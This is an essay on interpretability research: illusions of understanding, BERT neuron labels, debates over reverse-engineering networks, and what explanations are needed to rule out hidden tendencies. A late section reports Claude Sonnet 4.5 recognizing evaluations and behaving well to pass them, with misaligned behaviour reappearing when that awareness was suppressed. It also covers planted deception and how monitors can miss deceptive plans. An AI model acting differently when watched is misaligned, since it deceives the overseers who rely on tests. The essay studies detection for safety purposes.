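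Researchers working together can also believe they have covered everything when they haven't. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic units from which all finite groups are built, and the proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing proof, about 1,200 pages long, in 2004. Ten thousand interpretability researchers would face the same risk with less to guide them, since the mathematicians had an agreed list of cases to divide up.

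Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people may never understand a network trained on a complex task, but a more capable AI system might. That system could answer our questions about the network one at a time, and we could test its answers by intervening on the network, as the Anthropic group did with Texas and California. We would then have reliable predictions without a view of the whole, which might not satisfy us. Thurston describes people new to computers who print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't want the list. But the answers might be enough for someone who only has to decide whether a model is safe to use.

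## Discounting the feeling of having understood

Reliable answers may leave us unsatisfied, but people can also feel they have understood something and then fail to answer a simple question about it. The feeling would still be useful evidence if it came mainly with good explanations, and psychologists have tested whether it does.

### Explaining how a zip works

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people thought they understood everyday devices. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read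 an expert's explanation.

People rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it than before, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first study involved only 16 graduate students at Yale, but the result held in several larger groups, and later studies found it in experts and children too. People overestimated their knowledge less when it concerned facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films.

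The illusion was strongest for things whose workings people can see. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals drive the back wheel, and may mistake this for something they already knew. If they later draw the bicycle from memory with the chain around both wheels, they may only then notice that the front wheel couldn't steer. A reader who sees all of a system's parts in a labelled diagram could likewise assume that they know how the parts work together.

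Part of the drop in ratings may have other causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone asked how a wireless speaker works may think of the steps for pairing it with a phone. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people seem to learn about their general overconfidence as well as particular gaps. Neither result makes the first ratings more accurate.

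*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same illusion about their own explanations. They too depend on other people's knowledge, and can easily mistake knowing where to find an explanation for having one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

### The appeal of lower-level detail

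*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant facts about the brain make a psychological explanation more appealing. One of the phenomena explained was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble adopting another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

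The 81 participants without training in neuroscience rated each explanation from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant brain details hardly changed their average rating of good explanations, which was 0.86 without the details and 0.90 with them. The average for bad explanations rose from −0.73 to 0.16, or from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. The 22 students taking a neuroscience course also preferred the versions with brain details. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when these included the details.

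The added details made the explanations longer, which could have caused the effect by itself. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. In a second study, 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

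In 2016 the same three researchers, with Emily Hopkins as first author, tested whether the effect was specific to the brain. They added irrelevant information from a more fundamental science to explanations in several fields, such as chemistry in a biology explanation. People again preferred the longer versions, which referred to smaller components or more basic processes. In the University of Pennsylvania's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Weisberg connects this preference to the sensible habit of explaining things by their parts. Anyone explaining how a car works, for example, eventually has to describe its parts. People may have learned that good explanations often mention parts, and so prefer explanations that do, even when the parts explain nothing.

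Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts had failed by then. They also found that people judged the same brain study sound or unsound depending on whether they already agreed with its conclusion. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the related claim that pictures of brains are unduly persuasive. Several other groups did replicate the effect of neuroscience in text. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) looked for the broader preference for lower-level detail in three preregistered experiments, some with the same materials as the 2016 study, and didn't find it. They suggest that the preference may be weaker than researchers thought, and may be changing over time.

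These studies therefore give only moderate reason to think that parts make an explanation seem better than it is. They also don't show that explanations by parts are usually bad, because the researchers chose irrelevant details. A reader can check for this problem by deleting the sentences about parts and asking which questions the explanation can no longer answer. Without the valves, an explanation of the heart no longer covers why blood doesn't flow backwards, whereas the account of the curse of knowledge answers the same questions without the frontal lobes.

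People have other preferences that can mislead them. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, cited more causes, or added an empty label for the phenomenon. Buchner's "zymase" was close to such a label. Similarly, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

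### A formula that people could follow

Even a correct and complete explanation may not help people notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

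The two-fact formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw it were the best at guessing what the model would predict, an ability that understanding should provide. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. They would have done better by following the predictions more closely, since the model was more accurate than they were.

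The researchers had also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as the entire floor area. Everyone who had a model overestimated the price of this apartment, and people who could see the formula corrected the model's prediction less than people who couldn't. The same happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels and tested 750 new people.

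Two further experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula made people worse at correcting the model only if they hadn't seen the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and that guessing the model's prediction first may have pulled their own estimates towards it.

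The harm seems to have come more from distraction than from a false feeling of understanding. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were only a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. In the second experiment, the difference was not significant. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so the result might differ for experts or other tasks.

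The formula did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They could see how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would overprice. They had the same information as the participants, but they used it to look for a mistake.

### A neuron that seemed to be about songs

The formula for apartment prices was a true account of the model, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe explanations of neurons that seemed just as clear and were wrong. They gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in the model's last layer.

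The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of particular songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had an obvious label for the neuron.

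To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, but in only 14 per cent of sets chosen at random, so the patterns were real properties of the top sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the space of activations, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, also produced patterns 82 per cent of the time. Like the results from random networks that researchers use as controls, this shows that finding an easily labelled pattern is weak evidence that the model uses it.

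Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the ones farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along the same direction are about different things in different collections. Similarly, many of the northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking, while many of those in mainland Norway depend on fishing. Someone who had seen only the Italian villages might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking".

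BERT's neurons may still have stable meanings despite this result. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in about a quarter of the cases checked. But far fewer of these trends appeared in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A label that seems obvious after one collection of texts may therefore describe those texts as much as the neuron.

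### Whether the feeling has any use

In 2002 the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that scientists should give no weight to the sense of understanding. He attributed this sense partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after learning a result, that one would have expected it. According to Trout, scientists recognize a good explanation because it makes accurate predictions and survives tests. The sense of understanding adds nothing to that evidence, and may lead them to accept an explanation that lacks it.

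In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen agrees that the feeling is unreliable but objects that Trout's advice suits people with unlimited time. Scientific communities can test an explanation for generations, but someone deciding how to vote has to stop thinking at some point. Nguyen argues that we use confusion as a signal to keep inquiring and clarity as a signal to stop. This is often reasonable, because ideas that are easy to think about tend to be familiar, and familiarity often comes from experience.

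Someone can design a system of ideas to produce the signs of understanding without the substance. When we understand a subject, we can classify new cases quickly, see connections and produce explanations. A conspiracy theory lets its believers do all of this by attributing every event, and any disagreement with the theory, to the same hidden enemy. Its inventor can make it simpler than the facts allow, which an honest researcher can't do. If the theory feels clear early enough, believers stop inquiring before they find its flaws.

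Nguyen considers it plausible that clarity ends inquiry, but says the hypothesis needs more empirical research. If it is right, people can be deceived without anyone intending it. Nguyen's other example is official statistics, which institutions often adopt for good administrative reasons but which can make a complicated matter seem settled. Similarly, if interpretability researchers keep the methods that produce the most easily described parts, they could end up with parts that feel clear whether or not the model uses them.

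The feeling can still be some evidence of understanding. In 2021, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues reported that people's "aha" experiences while solving problems predicted correct solutions. In 2020, his group had found that artificially induced "aha" moments made facts feel true. Both findings fit Nguyen's view that the feeling is often useful but can have causes other than understanding. Puzzles have definite answers, so people get practice in telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas someone who labels neurons may never find out which labels were wrong.

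The philosopher Henk de Regt accepts that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, but thinks Trout has overlooked a kind of understanding that isn't a feeling. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they have the skills to use it. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks proposed testing this by asking whether the scientists can see what the theory implies in a particular case without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Kelvin's mechanical models gave him this ability, but other physicists acquired it from geometry or from practice with equations.

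De Regt's proposal is useful because other people can observe a skill, whereas only the person who has a feeling can report it. Philosophers disagree about whether the skill is part of understanding or, as Michael Strevens holds, only usually follows from it, but this makes little difference to someone designing a test. A more important limit is that people can be skilled with a false theory. An experienced astrologer, for example, can quickly say what a birth chart implies. De Regt therefore also requires explanations to fit the evidence. The participants who could predict the apartment model's outputs had an accurate formula, but someone can become equally fluent with a wrong account of a network.

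### Checks that replace the feeling

The simplest check is to predict new cases before seeing the results. Suppose a researcher believes that a neuron responds to questions about songs. A colleague could show her 20 new sentences, half of which strongly activate the neuron, and ask her which ones do. If she tossed a coin for each sentence, she would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that she knows something about the neuron.

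Her knowledge may still be limited to one kind of text. If all 20 sentences came from Quora, the label for neuron 221 might pass even though it would fail on Wikipedia or the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several collections. The new cases should also include some where a rival explanation predicts something different and some where the researcher changes the system.

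Repairing a fault is a stricter check, because it usually requires knowing what to change. Lazebnik's biologists couldn't fix a radio that was only out of tune. But a repair can also succeed when nobody knows what was wrong inside. Someone can fix a television by hitting it, and developers can often correct a language model by training it on more examples. A repair supports an explanation only if the explanation indicated beforehand which part to change and what else would change with it.

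The remaining check is to say what result would show the explanation is wrong. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that trying to falsify them makes scientists aware of what they don't know. He recommends preregistration (recording predictions and methods before collecting the data) and formal models, which make it harder to leave a step vague. For example, Zhong and colleagues could test the claim that a network adds by the Pizza procedure, because that procedure would produce particular errors, whereas almost any result would fit the claim that a neuron "is involved in language".

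These checks take time, and many people who have to judge an explanation can't do them. They can still ask the researchers which results they predicted in advance and which predictions failed.

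## Deciding how much explanation is enough for a learned system

How much of a network an explanation should cover depends on what the explanation is for. Some researchers want to reverse engineer whole models. Others think this is impossible, or not worth the effort when a partial explanation would do.

### Reading a network as a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared a trained network to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces from a programmer's code. The weights correspond to the instructions, the network's design to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory.

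He starts from the fact that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Considering only realistic ones doesn't help much, because almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. A programmer who reverse engineers an operating system has the same problem, and solves it by reading the code, which is much shorter than a list of the program's responses. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it does.

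The instruction *y* = *x* + 5 means little to a programmer who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for. Olah therefore thinks researchers must divide a network's activations into pieces they can understand independently, as a programmer divides memory into variables. He considers this more important than modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds a program without meaningful variables terrifying.

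The comparison with an operating system is less reassuring than it seems, because people wrote the operating system using variables, so a programmer knows there are some to find. Training doesn't guarantee that a network has comparable parts, and researchers have found many different ways to divide one network that pass the same test. A finite description can also be far too long. Spending one second on each of 100 billion weights would take about 3,200 years. Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and warned against hoping for short answers.

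Even a program that someone understands completely can behave in ways they can't foresee. A short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. A programmer in 1980 could have understood every line, but nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a less complete explanation. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would probably reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. Developers could repeat the scan after trying to correct those problems. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought it unacceptable to rely on extremely capable systems while knowing nothing about how they work,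 and he worried that AI was advancing faster than interpretability.

This aim doesn't require complete reverse engineering, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the whole body. But Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might let developers block every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions), which would require a much fuller explanation. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them.

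### Criteria for an explanation

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed four criteria for the explanations that mechanistic interpretability should produce. An explanation must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not other parts of the product, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. It must be ontic, referring to things that really exist in the network, whether or not anyone finds the account helpful. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output instead of citing a correlation or a general law. And it must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

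These criteria exclude much of what people call explanation. A scaling law is not causal-mechanistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one was not ontic, because the researchers had traced a different procedure. But an explanation can meet all four criteria and still be false. The Clock and the Pizza both meet the criteria, but where they disagree about the same network, at least one must be wrong.

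In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list virtues for comparing explanations, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be accurate and simple, account for several phenomena together, and lead to new research. It should also be hard to vary, which the physicist David Deutsch uses to mean that changing its details would spoil it. "This neuron is involved in language" is easy to vary, because replacing "language" with "grammar" would fit the evidence just as well.

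These virtues can conflict. Six parameter components give a simpler but less faithful explanation of why a model predicts "her" than 150 do, and a list of virtues doesn't determine how much faithfulness to give up for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the explanations extracted from networks.

Iwan Williams and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on why mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They think researchers with different questions may rightly divide it differently. Someone who accepts this view can still reject a division that leads to wrong predictions about what happens when a part is changed.

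Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that researchers should concentrate on how a system's parts work together. They criticized much work on explaining AI for dividing the problem into pieces and never returning to the whole, which leaves people unable to judge whether a system is safe. They recommended coordinating several methods to uncover a network's functional organization, as biologists do with organisms. They seem right about the goal, but researchers must choose some parts before they can describe how a system is organized, and a bad choice may hide that organization.

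### Whether the exceptions matter most

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms. They regard networks as complex systems, with many weak connections whose effects don't simply add up. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph of explanation takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. A longer summary would still leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

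Hendrycks and Hiscott think that taking models apart has a poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The parts they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following each molecule.

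Their argument is effective against one-paragraph explanations, but Olah didn't expect those either. The comparison with meteorology also supports decomposition more than they acknowledge. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres across and calculate how air, heat and water move between them, even though they don't follow individual molecules.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes the criticism of the field's record. He lists findings that led to better models. For example, the discovery of attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token helped researchers improve state space models, a different kind of network. His examples show that partial explanations can be useful, but they don't answer the point about exceptions.

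Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives another reason to expect many exceptions. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, networks often learn real regularities, but as a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited range of cases. The hypothesis is about what networks understand about the world, but if it is right, a faithful explanation of many networks would have to describe these rules one by one.

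Freeborn illustrates the difference with Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One network learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations, including the loops that Mars seems to make, but contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit. Freeborn built an elliptical orbit around the sun into a second version, so the network only had to find the orbit's parameters. It estimated the period at 687.05 days and the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, at 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 and 0.093.

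Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because training does little to replace a patchwork that already predicts well. A network is more likely to learn a general rule if training also favours small weights, the subject has a simple rule, and the network can represent it. The networks that learned clock arithmetic met these conditions. By contrast, a 2025 study he cites found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

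Researchers could test the hypothesis with ablation. They could find the parts a model uses to add two numbers in a sum, disable them, and check whether the model also gets worse at adding prices in a story. If it does, the model uses at least part of the same procedure for both. If it doesn't, and no backup parts have taken over, it probably uses separate procedures.

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 the Anthropic group found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that it reuses this feature to work out the year of a journal volume. But the hypothesis is only that fragmentation is common, so a few examples of reuse can't refute it. Freeborn's conditions are easier to test, because researchers can train the same network with and without the preference for small weights and compare how often different tasks share parts.

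### Usefulness first

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it no longer aims for complete explanations. The team recommends choosing problems that matter for making very capable AI safe, and measuring progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can score today, and success on it should be evidence of progress toward the real goal.

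The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed activations with less error, but couldn't say how low the error needed to be or what a reduction meant. It learned more by testing specific predictions. For example, it expected classifiers built from an autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar text, but they mostly didn't.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can take many attempts. With a debugger, a programmer can pause the program and inspect it directly. Gao thinks this kind of access matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model shares its developers' aims or that it only pretends to.

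Gao also wants measurable progress. According to Barez and colleagues, he proposes starting with loose tests of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and making the tests stricter as methods improve. Gao and DeepMind both use scores to avoid fooling themselves, but Gao's tests measure how good an explanation is, while DeepMind's measure what someone can do with it.

One reader of DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results, but we easily forget the curious people whose work led nowhere. The DeepMind team says only that more researchers who share its goals should take the pragmatic approach, and doesn't ask everyone to give up reverse engineering. This could be good advice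 even if complete explanations are possible.

### Predicting behaviour

Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't need to know its parts, because they can test it. If the model makes no serious mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen requests, they can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.1 per cent. At ten million requests a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 serious mistakes daily. Finding rarer failures requires many more tests or some idea of where to look.

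Knowing a system's parts becomes useful when conditions change. Gao and colleagues predicted their model's mistakes on long nested lists from its bracket circuit, without explaining the rest of the model. To predict behavior under new conditions, an explanation has to cover only the parts those conditions affect, though finding them may take some investigation.

### Repairing a fault

A repair requires a part to change, but it can succeed without a correct explanation. ROME, a method introduced in 2022, edits single facts in a language model. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds noise to the prompt so that the model stops giving the answer. She then restores the original activations one layer at a time, finds the layer that best brings the answer back, and changes that layer's weights.

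Early edits of this kind often damaged the model's other abilities, though later methods have reduced the problem. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the search hardly helps predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found where the model stores the fact.

Developers can sometimes avoid editing altogether. Barez and colleagues report that written instructions often control a model's behaviour better than interventions on its activations. Developers can also add a direction called a steering vector to the activations to encourage a behaviour, or subtract it to discourage one. The vector may stop working without warning on a different kind of text.

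An explanation can therefore be enough for a repair even if it is very incomplete and doesn't describe the system's parts. The developer still needs to know what else the repair changes. An explanation can suggest where to look for side effects, but only tests on other tasks can show whether there are any.

### Ruling out a hidden tendency

Showing that a model has no hidden tendency, for example to deceive people when it expects to get away with it, takes much more than showing that it has one. A single clear case can show that the tendency exists, but ruling it out requires accounting for everywhere it could be.

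Good behaviour in tests is not enough, as Anthropic found when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against the developers' intentions) on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

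This is good internal evidence that the original result was too favourable. It doesn't show how the model recognizes a test. The rate in ordinary use may also not be 8 per cent, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things too. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites this case as one where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

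Researchers can practise on tendencies they planted themselves. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and asked several teams to find it. Amodei reports that more than one team succeeded, and that some made good use of interpretability tools. In 2024, other researchers at Anthropic detected planted deceptive behaviour from a model's activations. These results show that the methods can find a tendency, but not how often they would miss one that arose during ordinary training.

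Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search 30 per cent of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched, such as only the components and connections in the top 10 per cent by estimated influence. If the search used a replacement for the model, such as one built from sparse autoencoders, the original could also contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks. Asking the model whether it has hidden aims can't establish whether it has a deception circuit either.

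A partial search can still make deception harder to hide. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, writes that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help when combined with other techniques. Suppose this gives each concept an 81 per cent chance of detection, and that a deceptive plan involves five concepts. If the misses are independent, a monitor would miss all five about once in 4,000 times. But if the monitor never learned to detect any of the five, it would miss the plan every time.

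To rule out a tendency, then, researchers need an account of the parts that leaves out too little to produce that tendency. Nobody has such an account of a leading language model. Internal evidence can currently reveal a problem or strengthen other evidence of safety, so Barez and colleagues recommend combining it with tests of behaviour and other safeguards.

### Adding to scientific knowledge

Scientists need to identify a system's parts to answer some questions but not others. They can state the laws of training, for example, without referring to individual components. To explain how a network performs a task, they need to describe the parts involved and how those parts are organized, but they can leave out the rest of the network. An explanation that applies to many networks is usually worth more than a complete explanation of a single network.

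Such an explanation can also be useful before it is complete. Researchers have repeatedly revised their explanation of the small networks that combine reorderings of a list. As Barez and colleagues recount, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the first explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both.

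Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof about each network's accuracy. For 45 per cent of the networks they trained on reorderings of five items, they could prove that the network was right at least 95 per cent of the time. This was about three times faster than checking every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.
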